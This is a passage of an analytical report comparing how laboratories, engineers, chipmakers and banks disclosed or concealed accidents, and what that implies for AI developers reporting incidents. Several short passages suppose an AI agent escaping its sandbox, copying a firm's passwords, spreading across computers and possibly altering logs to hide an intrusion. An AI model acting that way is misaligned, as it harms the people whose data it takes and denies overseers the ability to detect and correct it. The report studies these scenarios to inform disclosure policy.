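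On 30 June 2007 the CDC ordered Texas A&M University to stop all work on select agents. The order affected five laboratories and 120 employees, according to Campus Safety's *CDC Temporarily Halts Bioterrorism Research at Texas A&M* (2007). A CDC spokesman told CIDRAP that the agency had never issued such a broad order (*CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab*). In February 2008 the university agreed to pay a $1 million fine, the largest the responsible inspector general had imposed for breaking the select agent rules, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *A&M to Pay $1 Million for Safety Failures at Biodefense Labs* (2008). The university's new president told reporters that she had proposed the large sum herself so that research could restart sooner (CIDRAP, *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*, 2008).

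The penalties covered many other safety failures as well as the concealment, and nothing shows how much of the punishment was due to each. The case therefore doesn't prove that hiding an accident is worse for an institution than reporting it. The CDC might have suspended some of the work even if the university had reported on time, since a prompt report would probably have brought inspectors looking for these same failures.

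The accident caused one serious illness and three exposures without symptoms. The university's silence seems to have added little to that harm. A report sent when the university confirmed the *Brucella* illness would have reached the CDC around April 2006, too late to prevent the Q fever exposures. There was little danger of an outbreak because *Brucella* has not been known to spread between people. A year's silence about a contagious germ such as the SARS virus could have been disastrous. The CDC did lose a year in which it could have corrected the laboratory's faults, and nobody can say what accidents those faults might have caused in that time.

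The case fits the economic models fairly well, since the university stayed silent until exposure became more likely. The risk of exposure came from a public records law and one persistent group, which no longer exists. Texas A&M is a public university, so outsiders had a right to its documents. They have no such right at a private AI developer, so someone who suspected an unreported incident there would have to rely on a leak, a lawsuit or a regulator that can demand records.

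### The CDC's anthrax scare, 2014

On 5 June 2014 a scientist at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them, so that colleagues could study them with a faster identification method. The scientist put some of the material on growth plates to check that the bacteria were dead. Nothing had grown after 24 hours, and the rest went to laboratories with much lighter protection. The plates should then have gone into a steam steriliser, but its door was hard to open, so they went back into an incubator.

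On 13 June, eight days after the event, a second scientist took the plates out and found anthrax growing on one of them. The steriliser's door had stuck, and the CDC (2014) stated that nobody would have discovered the problem if the steriliser had worked as planned.

After that, the news spread quickly, at least to senior officials and people outside the agency. CDC director Thomas Frieden learned of the incident the same day, he told reporters at a press conference transcribed in ISHN's *CDC chief on recent lab incidents* (2014). Congress and the public learned of it on 19 June, six days after first detection, according to a staff memo for the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Hearing on “Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident”* (2014).

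The people at risk fared worse. Some who worked near the affected laboratories learned of the problem when they saw colleagues closing and disinfecting rooms. Outside inspectors found that warning signs went up days late and that at least some workers had no medical examination until five days after notification. The agency's clinic was unsure how many people might need it. Staff were told they were in no danger while crews decontaminated their corridors. On 20 June, the day after the public announcement, Frieden emailed staff to apologise for the delay.

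Nobody seems to have wanted a cover-up. The CDC's report says that some staff had "serious reservations" about telling people widely before they had gathered and checked enough information. The agency concluded that it should have told people earlier, "even if more complete information was not yet available". A preliminary notice asking everyone who had been near the affected rooms to come to the clinic would have been enough.

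Speaking early would have had a drawback too. Frieden told Congress in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* that the CDC had recommended antibiotics for 81 staff and had established by 30 June that only about half of them could have had any contact with the material. The others had taken drugs with possible side effects unnecessarily. Still, anthrax often develops within five to seven days, so a five-day wait for an examination could have done far more harm if the spores had been alive. Nobody fell ill, and later experiments suggested that the acid had killed all or nearly all of the bacteria.

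### The bird flu sample that took 47 days to reach the top

The CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) describes how a scientist in its influenza division probably contaminated a sample of a much milder flu strain with H5N1 on 17 January 2014. H5N1 is a bird flu that kills poultry and can make people severely ill. The scientist had been in a hurry to get to a meeting. The work needed at least 90 minutes, but door records showed that the scientist took viruses from the freezer and left the suite within 51 minutes. In March the CDC sent some of the sample to a government poultry laboratory in Georgia, where chickens unexpectedly died. The laboratory found H5N1 and told the CDC.

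| Date in 2014 | Who heard about the contamination |
|---|---|
| 23 May | The leader of the CDC team that had supplied the sample |
| 23 June | The branch chief, then the leader of a second CDC team using the same sample |
| 2 July | The director of the influenza division |
| 7 July | The division's lead scientist for select agents |
| 9 July | The CDC's compliance officer, the federal select agent programme and the agency's senior leaders |
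| 11 July | The public |

The team leader confirmed the poultry laboratory's finding on 23 May, the day it arrived, so that was the date of first detection. The CDC's leaders learned of it 47 days later. In remarks reprinted by ISHN, Frieden told the press on 11 July that he had known for less than 48 hours. He called the incident the most distressing of that summer's, partly because of this delay.

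The team leader first worried that the mistake had wasted a colleague's time and money. The team leader later considered reporting it, but decided against it because the virus had never left high-containment rooms and so did not count as a "release". The official guidance was unclear on this point. The division had finished a flow chart for reporting problems only two weeks earlier, but it covered only exposures, injuries and illnesses. The poultry laboratory did not bring up reporting either.

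The branch chief's first thought was also practical: whether any other team had the virus. The matter then went no further for nine days, until the chief and the team leader were both in the office. The division director felt there was too little information to decide whether to report it, and then waited for a day when everyone could meet.

The CDC concluded that the team leader's delay "does not appear to have been deliberate". The agency was judging itself, mostly from interviews, and a team leader who had wanted to hide the mistake would be unlikely to admit it. But the conclusion is believable because the later delays look ordinary. By July several people knew about the mistake and none had an obvious reason to hide it, yet the news took a week to get from the division director to the regulator.

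Even without a motive for concealment, the failure to report the contamination within the agency prolonged the risk. The second team went on using material from the contaminated sample for a month after the first team had confirmed the problem, when a single email could have warned it. Its members worked in high containment and nobody is known to have caught the virus, but they did not know what they were handling, and their results could have been wrong. The first team had also planned to send the sample to a children's research hospital. It never did, but the CDC could find no record that anyone had destroyed the sample.

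According to the CDC's own chronology, strange test results led to the discovery of the bird flu case. On 23 June, four days after the anthrax announcement, the second team's leader wrote to the first team about the results and asked for the sample to be checked. The first team told the branch chief that same day. The anthrax news may have made people more willing to admit the mistake, but the CDC's report does not mention any such influence. Several news reports instead credited the anthrax inquiry with uncovering the case. Scientific American wrote that the CDC had discovered it during the investigation that followed the anthrax scare, and TradeArabia made the same link in its headline, *US anthrax probe reveals new bird flu mishap*. The two may have become linked because the CDC's leaders learned of the bird flu case just as they were finishing the anthrax report.

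A reporter asked Frieden at the press conference whether staff had been afraid to tell their managers. He said only that the agency would try to understand the delay. He had also announced disciplinary action for anyone who had known of an incident and not reported it promptly, while his new director of laboratory safety said that people needed to be comfortable reporting. These messages are hard to reconcile, because the threat of discipline gives someone who is already three weeks late with bad news a reason to say nothing. Frieden seems to have seen part of the problem, because he told Congress days later that a rise in reports could be a sign of a healthier safety culture.

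An AI developer could easily reason as the team leader did. An engineer might find that an agent got out of its sandbox but stayed on the company's own network, decide that nothing "escaped", fix the settings and move on. If passwords the agent copied turn up elsewhere a month later, the chief executive can truthfully say that the company acted as soon as its leaders knew. If a reporting deadline starts only when senior management learns of an event, none of the 47 days of the CDC's delay would have counted towards it. Managers at the AI companies that gave late notice in 2026 may also have learned of the incidents late, which would explain part of the delay before outsiders heard.

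### The cover-ups that nobody has found

All of these cases eventually became public, so they are a poor guide to how often organisations hide accidents or how often they succeed.

Suppose laboratories have 100 accidents, report 60 and hide 40, and ten of the hidden ones later come out. The public record then contains 70 accidents, of which ten, or 14%, were initially concealed. If the laboratories hide only 20 and ten still come out, the record contains 90 accidents, of which 11% were initially concealed. The true rate of concealment has halved, from 40% to 20%, but the rate in the public record has fallen by only about three percentage points. Researchers cannot calculate the true rate from the public record unless they know what share of hidden accidents eventually come out.

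Cover-ups that fail are unlikely to be typical. Sverdlovsk left dozens of graves in one part of a city cemetery, and Texas A&M had records that it was legally required to release. A leak that made nobody ill, in a private laboratory whose staff kept quiet, would leave neither kind of evidence. The record therefore makes concealment look deadlier and more likely to fail than it usually is. It also makes concealment look shorter. A smallpox outbreak that followed a Soviet weapons test in 1971 became widely known only in 2002, and any accident from that year that is still secret is missing from the record.

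Even an honest laboratory cannot report an accident that no one detected. The CDC's anthrax incident would have gone undetected if a steriliser had been working. While reviewing it, the agency counted four similar incidents that it knew of over the previous decade, including one in 2006 in which the same laboratory had sent live anthrax to two others. Frieden admitted that the CDC had dealt with these one at a time and missed the pattern.

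A single well-documented case can establish that something is possible, but not how often it happens. Sverdlovsk is good evidence that a false explanation can misdirect medical help, and the bird flu sample that a vague definition can delay a report for weeks. Estimating how often these things happen would require a count of accidents that doesn't depend on anyone's decision to report them. For AI developers, outside auditors could read a random sample of old logs and check how many of the incidents they found had been reported to a manager, a victim or a regulator. This would rarely work for laboratories, because the escape of a germ usually leaves no log.

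## Early disclosure of laboratory accidents: SARS and foot-and-mouth disease

The SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Singapore in 2003 and from another in Beijing in 2004. In both cities, officials told the public the day after the first positive test. The Singapore accident infected one person, who recovered, while the Beijing accident led to nine confirmed cases and one death. The speed of disclosure after a positive test therefore cannot explain most of the difference in harm.

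SARS, or severe acute respiratory syndrome, is a lung disease that spread to many countries in 2003. Beijing alone had 2,521 probable cases and 193 deaths that spring, according to *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2006). By the time the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the epidemic over in July, many laboratories held samples of the virus.

### Singapore, 2003

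On 23 August 2003, a 27-year-old research student visited Singapore's Environmental Health Institute, a government laboratory, to work on West Nile virus. He developed a fever around midnight on 26 August. A hospital emergency department found nothing on his chest X-ray on 29 August and sent him home. When he returned on 3 September, the hospital admitted and isolated him. He tested positive for SARS on 8 September, which was the first detection because nobody at the laboratory had noticed an accident.

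The next day, the health ministry published *The New Probable SARS Case* (2003), in which it gave a chronology of the illness and said that the source was still unknown. By then the ministry had notified WHO of the case and ordered 25 of the student's contacts into home quarantine, and both laboratories where he worked had stopped their research.

Singapore's health ministry disclosed the case before experts agreed that the patient had SARS. WHO told the ministry that the case did not meet its definition, and a WHO spokeswoman called the information "conflicting" the same day, according to Scoop's *WHO says suspected case of SARS in Singapore cannot be confirmed yet*. The ministry then sent samples to the CDC in the United States, and the CDC's *SARS Coronavirus Infection in Singapore Patient* (2003) supported Singapore's results on 18 September. Waiting for the CDC's findings would have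 delayed disclosure by nine days.

Early disclosure made travel from Singapore harder. Beijing's airport kept aircraft from Singapore away from its main terminal, and Hong Kong and Taipei tightened health checks on travellers, as Arab News' *Singapore Labs Investigated in Mystery SARS Case* reported. But WHO said on 10 September that Singapore was safe to visit, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO says Singapore SARS case not a big concern* (2003). Disclosure also let other places prepare. Hong Kong's health department wrote to local doctors on the day of the announcement and again the next day, in *A Probable SARS Case in Singapore* (2003).

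Two weeks after the announcement, an 11-member panel of local and foreign experts, led by an Australian biosafety specialist, concluded that SARS virus had contaminated the student's West Nile samples. The frozen specimen he had handled on 23 August contained both viruses, and the virus from his body closely matched the only SARS strain the laboratory kept, according to *SARS nearly escapes from lab via researcher*. The institute specialised in diseases such as dengue, but it had agreed to grow SARS virus during the epidemic to help researchers develop diagnostic kits, according to its parent bodies' *ENV/NEA Statement On Report Of The Review Panel* (2003).

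It is harder to show that the announcement protected anyone. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* counts 84 people who had contact with the student, including eight in his household, and none of them caught the disease. His family lived with him through a week of fever before the hospital admitted him, when nobody suspected SARS, so disclosure cannot explain why they stayed well. The quarantine would have mattered if one of them had been infected, because SARS can take about ten days to produce symptoms. A relative infected on 2 September might have fallen ill as late as 12 September, three days after the announcement.

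### Beijing, 2004

The first patient in Beijing was Song, a 26-year-old postgraduate at the National Institute of Virology, who fell ill on 25 March 2004. The institute studied the SARS virus, but neither her laboratory nor the hospitals she visited suspected SARS. She travelled by train between Beijing and Anhui, her home province, while she was ill. A nurse who had looked after her developed symptoms on 5 April. Song's mother, who had also cared for her, developed symptoms on 8 April and later died.

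Doctors first thought the nurse had tuberculosis. Her blood tested positive for SARS antibodies on 21 April, and the health ministry announced a suspected case the next day, as China Daily's *Beijing reports one suspected SARS case* (2004) recorded. The ministry also told WHO. A year earlier, China had been widely accused of covering up the start of the epidemic, and it had promised to be more open.

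| | Singapore, 2003 | Beijing, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| First patient's first symptoms | 26 August | 25 March |
| First positive test | 8 September | 21 April |
| Public announcement | 9 September | 22 April |
| Laboratory stopped work | By 9 September | 23 April |
| Days from first symptoms to first positive test | 13 | 27 |
| Confirmed cases | 1 | 9 |
| Deaths | 0 | 1 |
| People in quarantine | 25 on the day of the announcement | 862 in total |

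The quarantine figures differ between sources. Dawn's *Fresh Sars case in Singapore* (2003) put the Singapore number above 50, which may include laboratory staff who had to stay at home. CDC's *SARS Update* (2004) reported nearly 1,000 contacts under medical observation in Beijing and Anhui on 26 April. The table's figure of 862 comes from Liang and colleagues, who give both 21 and 23 April as the date of Song's diagnosis.

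The two cities differ most in how long the diagnosis took. If doctors had identified Song's illness after 13 days, as they did with the Singapore case, they would have done so on 7 April, too late to protect her mother or the nurse. But after the nurse fell ill, she first had contact with her parents and aunt on 8 April, and with two patients who shared her hospital room on 12 April. A second researcher at the institute fell ill on 17 April, so he probably caught the virus on or after 7 April. A diagnosis on that date might therefore have prevented up to six of the nine cases, but only if officials had closed the laboratory and found the nurse within a day.

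Better surveillance explains some of Singapore's advantage. WHO's *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003) attributes the quick detection to the hospital's procedures. In China, daily nationwide reporting of SARS cases ended on 1 April, a week after Song fell ill.

Luck probably explains some of it too. The Singapore student left home only to see doctors, and he didn't cough until after the hospital had isolated him. In the Chinese outbreak, seven hospitals treated or assessed patients on open wards before anyone suspected SARS, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004). A researcher in Taiwan who caught SARS in a laboratory in December 2003 also infected nobody else. Most reported laboratory accidents kill nobody. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count of 309 infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them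 fatal.

The one-day lag may also understate the Beijing institute's delay. Investigators later found that two other workers there, who had been experimenting with the SARS virus, had suffered a similar illness in early February. Both had antibodies to the virus. If anyone at the institute suspected SARS at the time, first detection was in February and the notification lag was about eleven weeks. Liang and colleagues do not say whether anyone did. As with the CDC's bird flu sample, people in the organisation had information that should have raised concern, but they did not pass it on.

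After the announcement, the internet company Sina.com quickly sent Song's itinerary to subscribers of its mobile news service and suggested that people who might have met her see a doctor, according to NNBW's *China reports four new suspected SARS cases*. Only a public message could reach strangers who had shared her train carriage. All nine patients already had symptoms by 19 April, so the announcement came too late to prevent their infections. It may have prevented a further round, because officials could then isolate the patients and watch their contacts. In May, WHO judged the outbreak contained and praised the authorities for acting quickly once they had recognised it, according to CIDRAP News' *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause still unclear* (2004).

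Investigators did not find the cause until July. Staff had most likely treated the virus with chemicals to kill it, then moved it to an ordinary laboratory without checking that the treatment had worked. The seven-member Chinese panel included experts from the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, the institute's own parent body, though WHO specialists supported it. Singapore's panel had an outside chair and finished in two weeks, but its problem was easier because one frozen specimen provided most of the answer.

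### Pirbright, 2007

Foot-and-mouth disease is a highly infectious viral disease of cattle, pigs and sheep. An epidemic in 2001 cost the United Kingdom about £8 billion and led to the slaughter of more than four million animals. In 2007 the virus reached farms from Pirbright, a site in Surrey shared by the publicly funded Institute for Animal Health and a vaccine factory belonging to the private company Merial. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008) reviewed the government's response.

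A farmer noticed that one of his cattle was unwell on 29 July and called government vets on the evening of 2 August. At 17.50 the next day, the institute told Defra, the ministry responsible for farming, that a sample had tested positive. The government announced the outbreak that evening and by 21.30 had banned the movement of livestock throughout Great Britain.

On 4 August the institute's scientists identified the strain. Pirbright was the only place in the country known to hold it, so the result made their own site the main suspected source. Within the day, the government drew a control zone around the site as well as the farm and commissioned two inquiries, and Merial suspended its work with live virus. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, led one of the inquiries. Its *Initial Report On Potential Biosecurity Breaches At Pirbright* (2007), published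 on 7 August, said that the virus might have come from the site and named both organisations there.

The 2007 outbreak ended with eight infected premises and 2,160 animals killed, compared with 2,026 infected premises in 2001. The two outbreaks differed in more than the speed of the movement ban, which in 2001 came three days after the first confirmed case. In 2001, about three weeks passed between the first likely symptoms and the first report to government vets, and by then the virus had reached at least 57 premises. In 2007, the farmer called within four days, and the area had few livestock. Anderson thinks the ban and the low density of animals both helped.

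The European Union banned British exports of livestock and meat from susceptible animals on 6 August. Defra estimated that the outbreak cost it £47 million and the livestock industry £100 million. Sheep farmers in Scotland and Wales, hundreds of kilometres from the virus, could not bring their animals down from the hills to market. These losses came from the disease and the rules for controlling it, and would probably have been much the same if nobody had mentioned Pirbright. Investigators knew where to look because the site had been named, and they soon found leaking drains.

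### Blame and reassurance before the facts were in

The government was right to name the Pirbright site on the second day, but anyone who had named a culprit would have been guessing. An independent laboratory compared the outbreak virus with the stocks held there. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) reports that the outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five points in the genetic sequence and from the institute's at six. These results were too close to show which stock the virus came from.

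HSE's final report, published on 7 September, found that live virus had probably entered the drains from Merial, which had been growing it in 6,000-litre batches. But HSE still could not say with certainty which organisation was responsible, according to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007). A Merial employee who had an allotment beside one of the infected farm's fields also came under suspicion, but Spratt thought it very unlikely that this person had caused the outbreak.

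The officials' worst statements were reassurances. On the morning of 3 August, before any test result, they agreed a media line stressing that Pirbright operated to the highest standard of biosecurity. But the institute, Merial and Defra had been discussing for several years whether to replace the site's old drains. Defra's inspector thought live virus probably entered the drains but trusted the final chemical treatment to kill it. Officials could have said they did not know whether Pirbright was involved.

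The second mistake came on 8 September, when the chief veterinary officer declared the outbreak over on the first day European rules allowed. Three days later another farmer reported sick cattle. The disease had spread to a farm the searches had missed. According to Anderson, farmers had cooperated in August but were now impatient and ready to challenge what officials told them.

### What the laboratories could not have done alone

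In all three cases, somebody outside the laboratory noticed the problem first. Hospital doctors found the SARS cases, and a farmer found the sick cattle. Until then, the laboratories' managers apparently had nothing to disclose, so even honest managers would not have reported the accidents sooner.

Outsiders also ran tests that people could trust. The CDC checked Singapore's results, a laboratory in Hong Kong confirmed the Beijing cases, and an independent laboratory sequenced the Pirbright viruses. The Pirbright institute ran its own tests too, but few people would have believed it if it had found that its own stock was not the source. After an AI intrusion, outside forensic specialists could similarly check the developer's logs.

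The Pirbright inquiries also had the advantage that their members would not have to pay for the repairs. Defra licensed and inspected the site and also funded about 65% of the institute's work there, which Spratt thought could look like a conflict of interest. A separate review of the regulations, quoted in a House of Commons committee's *Sixth Report*, concluded that an independent regulator would have made sure the drains worked.

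On 19 November a faulty valve at Merial again let live virus into the drains. This time the drains contained it, because the government had insisted on improvements before letting Merial restart. Even so, the institute said nobody had told it that Merial was producing vaccine again. The two organisations shared a drain, but even after the recent disaster they still did not have the information-sharing agreement that Merial's licence required.

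In Singapore, the panel could compare the country's three laboratories of this type, which no single laboratory could have done. It found wide differences in their safety practices and recommended national legislation and regular audits. WHO began revising its advice on handling the virus. At Sverdlovsk, by contrast, the people who controlled the evidence kept it from investigators, and the cause remained disputed for more than a decade.

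### How far the comparison with AI goes

Singapore's announcement is a good model for a developer's preliminary notice. It covered what had happened and when, who was in quarantine, and what the ministry did not know. A developer could do the same on the first day. The Pirbright case suggests leaving out general praise for the organisation's safety standards and any claim that the danger has passed.

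An all-clear is even harder to justify after an AI incident than after a SARS outbreak. Someone exposed to SARS who is still well after about two weeks is probably safe. WHO considered the Beijing outbreak contained because more than three weeks had passed since doctors isolated the last patient. If an AI agent may have copied a booking firm's passwords, there is no date after which the firm is safe, because somebody could use them a year later. Changing the passwords would solve that problem, but stolen patient records and model weights have no similar fix.

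Investigators of an AI incident also have no equivalent of a blood test to show whether an intrusion occurred. Logs can link a login to a particular agent, much as a genome can link a patient's infection to a laboratory's strain. But if six hours of logs are missing, investigators can't rule out an intrusion during that time, and an agent or a thief may have altered the remaining logs.

The information hazard was close to zero in all three laboratory cases, because announcing an infection does not teach anyone how to cause one. A reader of the Singapore panel's report who wanted to infect people, for example, would still have needed the virus. The hazard may be greater when an AI developer discloses an incident. The cases support warning people quickly and naming the likely source, but they provide little evidence on whether to publish technical details.

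Disclosure may also need to be faster for an AI incident. The Singapore student was ill for 13 days before anyone identified his disease, and he infected nobody. An agent with stolen passwords could reach many computers in an hour, so a one-day delay, which was excellent for SARS, might be too long for the booking firm. Britain's quick response in 2007 also depended on plans that officials had written after 2001, which set out who was in charge and what they could order. A developer that reports an escaped agent to a government agency will get a comparable response only if the agency already has similar plans in place.

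Finally, an infected person usually feels ill and eventually sees a doctor, which is how the SARS accidents came to light without help from the laboratories. The booking firm may never notice a single login on a Saturday morning, so it relies much more on the developer for warning than the patients in Singapore and Beijing relied on the laboratories.

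## Cases for keeping a danger quiet while it is repaired

The laboratory accidents carried almost no information hazard, so keeping them quiet did little to benefit the public. Secrecy is easier to justify when someone can repair the danger and publicity might make it worse before the repair is done. Defenders of secrecy can point to a New York skyscraper with weak joints, a flaw in most of the world's computer processors, a British bank that ran short of cash, and weaknesses that AI models found in the mathematics of encryption.

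### Citicorp Center, 1978

The 59-storey Citicorp tower in Manhattan stands on four nine-storey stilts, one under the middle of each side rather than at the corners, because a church occupied one corner of the site. In June 1978, the year after the tower opened, a student's phone call prompted its structural engineer, William LeMessurier, to work out how diagonal winds, which push on two sides at once, would affect it.

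According to *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), LeMessurier found that diagonal winds raised the strain in some of the tower's braces by 40%. He had recently learned that the builders had bolted the braces together instead of welding them. The bolts have to resist only the part of the wind's pull that the building's weight doesn't cancel out. Suppose the wind pulls with a force of 100 and the weight presses back with 75, leaving 25 for the bolts. If the pull rises to 140, the bolts have to carry 65, which is 160% more. These forces are invented, but 160% is the increase LeMessurier calculated.

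He estimated that a storm strong enough to bring the tower down would occur about once every 16 years. A 410-ton concrete block that damped the building's swaying would lengthen that interval to 55 years, but it ran on electricity, which a storm might cut off. Over ten years, the chance of collapse would be about 48% without the block and 17% with it.

LeMessurier considered saying nothing. He confirmed the design error on 24 July and told Citicorp nine days later, on 2 August. He spent most of that time working out how bad the danger was. But the architect's lawyer advised him to consult his insurers before telling the bank, and someone at the insurance company warned him not to discuss the matter with anyone else.

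Welders then fixed steel plates over the joints. They worked through the night and stopped at daybreak, before office workers returned, according to 99% Invisible's *Structural Integrity*. Three weather services watched for storms around the clock, and 2,500 Red Cross volunteers were on standby. City building officials and the police also knew. Kremer writes in *(Re)examining the Citicorp Case* that the planners prepared to evacuate the tower and 156 city blocks around it, but meant to tell the people there only if a hurricane was approaching. Hurricane Ella came up the coast during the repairs but never made landfall. The public heard nothing until 1995, after Morgenstern overheard the story at a party.

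This is a strong case for quiet repair. The people who could fix the tower knew about the fault within days, the public could not have helped with the repairs, and nobody got hurt. LeMessurier later said it would have been wrong to terrorise people who didn't need to be terrorised.

Kremer's main objection is that the people involved lied. A Citicorp executive told the Wall Street Journal that engineers had assured the bank the building was in no danger. The city's acting building commissioner backed up the story, and LeMessurier told the trade magazine Engineering News-Record that the tower had more support than it needed. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers later considered a very similar case. It accepted that avoiding panic was a legitimate aim but ruled that withholding critical information from thousands of people at risk was "not a valid alternative".

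The secrecy also achieved less than it seems to have. Nobody could have used knowledge of the flaw to cause a hurricane, so there was almost no information hazard. The planners feared panic, but they never found out whether New Yorkers would have panicked. Someone living nearby who knew about the joints could have stayed with relatives on stormy nights. Instead, the plan relied on evacuating, at short notice, a large number of people who had never heard of it.

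The secrecy also lasted about 17 years longer than the repair, and during that time engineers elsewhere could not use the case to check their own towers. In 1996 LeMessurier told an audience at MIT that he knew of another fifty-storey building that was likely to collapse, but would not name it.

The danger may have been smaller than LeMessurier thought. Much of the story comes from him, and two of his senior colleagues told Kremer that engineers did consider diagonal winds when they designed the tower. Michael Greenburg's book *The Great Miscalculation* gives a less flattering account of people's motives, according to a review in ENR (formerly Engineering News-Record). Engineers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) later reassessed the design with modern methods and concluded that diagonal winds were not the threat LeMessurier had believed. They also questioned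 whether the tower had needed the repairs. If they are right, Citicorp is weaker evidence that a quiet repair can prevent a disaster.

### Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18

Computer security researchers routinely keep flaws quiet while they are repaired, usually until a set date. Under "coordinated vulnerability disclosure", they tell the vendor first, and the flaw becomes public when the patch is ready or the deadline passes. OpenAI followed this practice with a software company in July 2026. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles such reports, normally allows 45 days. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used products, allows 90 days, plus another 30 for users to install a patch that arrives on time. If attackers are already using the flaw, it allows only seven days. The deadline keeps pressure on the vendor, much as in the model by Arora,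 Telang and Xu.

The processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre strained this system. To save time, processors predict which instructions will come next and run them early. Researchers discovered that a malicious program could exploit this to read data it should not have access to, such as another program's passwords. Project Zero told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017. The usual 90-day deadline for disclosure would have fallen around the start of September, but rival companies had to work together on a repair that changed operating systems, web browsers and the processors' internal code. The companies agreed to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018.

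The embargo held for seven months and then broke six days early. Developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, write their code in the open, so they had to post part of the repair publicly. Outsiders noticed a large, hurried change with little explanation. An AMD engineer had also written publicly that AMD's chips did not need it, which suggested that Intel's did. The Register, a technology news site, published the story on 2 January, and the companies confirmed the flaws the next day.

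By then the largest companies had patches ready or nearly ready, and nobody had found an attack that used the flaws. Publishing in June would have exposed billions of devices whose owners could have done little but wait for patches. This case is better evidence for secrecy than the Citicorp case, because here a public account could have taught attackers what to do.

The companies, however, mostly chose to tell one another and their biggest partners. Many smaller cloud companies and the developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, learned about the flaws when the public did and had to start their repairs from scratch. US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, also learned about them only then. Intel later told Congress that it had not informed US-CERT because it had seen no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws. The Wall Street Journal reported that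 Intel had told some Chinese companies before it told the US government. This worried members of Congress, although no evidence emerged that China had used the information.

A government agency could not have patched an Intel processor, but it could have asked whether hospitals and power companies would be warned, and might have begun preparing them. The long embargo didn't guarantee good repairs either. Later in January, Intel had to ask customers to stop installing some of its updates because they made computers restart unexpectedly.

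Several research groups found Meltdown independently during 2017, which points to a risk in relying on an embargo. If three or four teams can find the same flaw within months, a well-funded attacker may find it too, and nobody outside the embargo will know to look for signs of an attack.

### Northern Rock, 2007

Northern Rock was a British bank that financed its mortgages largely by borrowing from other institutions. When it could no longer borrow enough from them in August 2007, it asked the Bank of England for an emergency loan. The authorities planned to announce the loan on Monday 17 September, then brought the date forward as rumours spread. The BBC broke the news on the evening of Thursday 13 September, before the announcement was ready. The next morning, customers queued outside the branches to withdraw their savings, in the first run on a British high-street bank for more than a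 century.

Disclosure alone may not explain the run, because the limits of British deposit insurance gave customers good reason to queue. The insurance then covered the first £2,000 in full and only 90% of the next £33,000. If the bank failed, someone with £20,000 in it could have lost £1,800, and someone with £50,000 could have lost £18,300. Either might have waited months for the insured part. They could avoid both the loss and the wait by queuing for a morning to withdraw their money.

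The queues shrank after the government promised on Monday evening to guarantee the deposits. Customers knew as much about the bank's troubles then as they had on Friday, but they no longer stood to lose anything. This suggests that much of the damage came from announcing the problem without protecting savers. A guarantee on Thursday night might have prevented most of the queues, but this is uncertain because some of the most anxious customers had already withdrawn their money by Monday.

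Secrecy could not have saved Northern Rock's business model, because its professional lenders had been pulling out since August 2007, but it might have prevented the run by the public. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament that he would have preferred to lend in secret but believed that European market rules prevented it. In the autumn of 2008, the Bank did lend secretly to two much larger banks, RBS and HBOS. The lending peaked at about £62 billion, and the Bank revealed it only in November 2009, when the danger had passed. Savers did not queue outside either bank. However, Lloyds shareholders voted to take over HBOS in November 2008 without knowing about the loans, and some of them later sued.

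In a bank run, fear itself does the harm, because a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will. Most AI incidents are different. An escaped agent, for example, does not become more capable because people are frightened of it. The need to prepare before making an announcement still applies. If a developer announces that passwords were stolen without saying whose they are or how to change them, users have a reason to panic but don't know how to protect themselves.

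### The encryption weaknesses that AI found

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are supposed to be too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's "post-quantum" standards, newer methods designed to resist future quantum computers. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

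The companies do publish weaknesses when they think it is safe. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher, neither of which affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published theoretical attacks on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), it had first shown those results to the government and outside cryptographers. The companies held back the other findings because those affect encryption that people rely on now.

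In this case the companies told an outside authority early. They say they reported the weaknesses promptly, and *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that they had been in private talks with the government since the summer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and spies on foreign ones, issued a public warning with two other US offices on 2 December. The agencies wrote that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but they did not name any broken method. The NSA urged operators of classified systems to move to post-quantum encryption immediately.

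Secrecy is useful here because replacing the internet's encryption takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027. Matishak and Martin note that a presidential order signed in June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. If the companies published a working attack now, criminals and foreign governments could use it on everyone who had not yet switched. Spies are also storing encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and new encryption won't protect the messages they already have.

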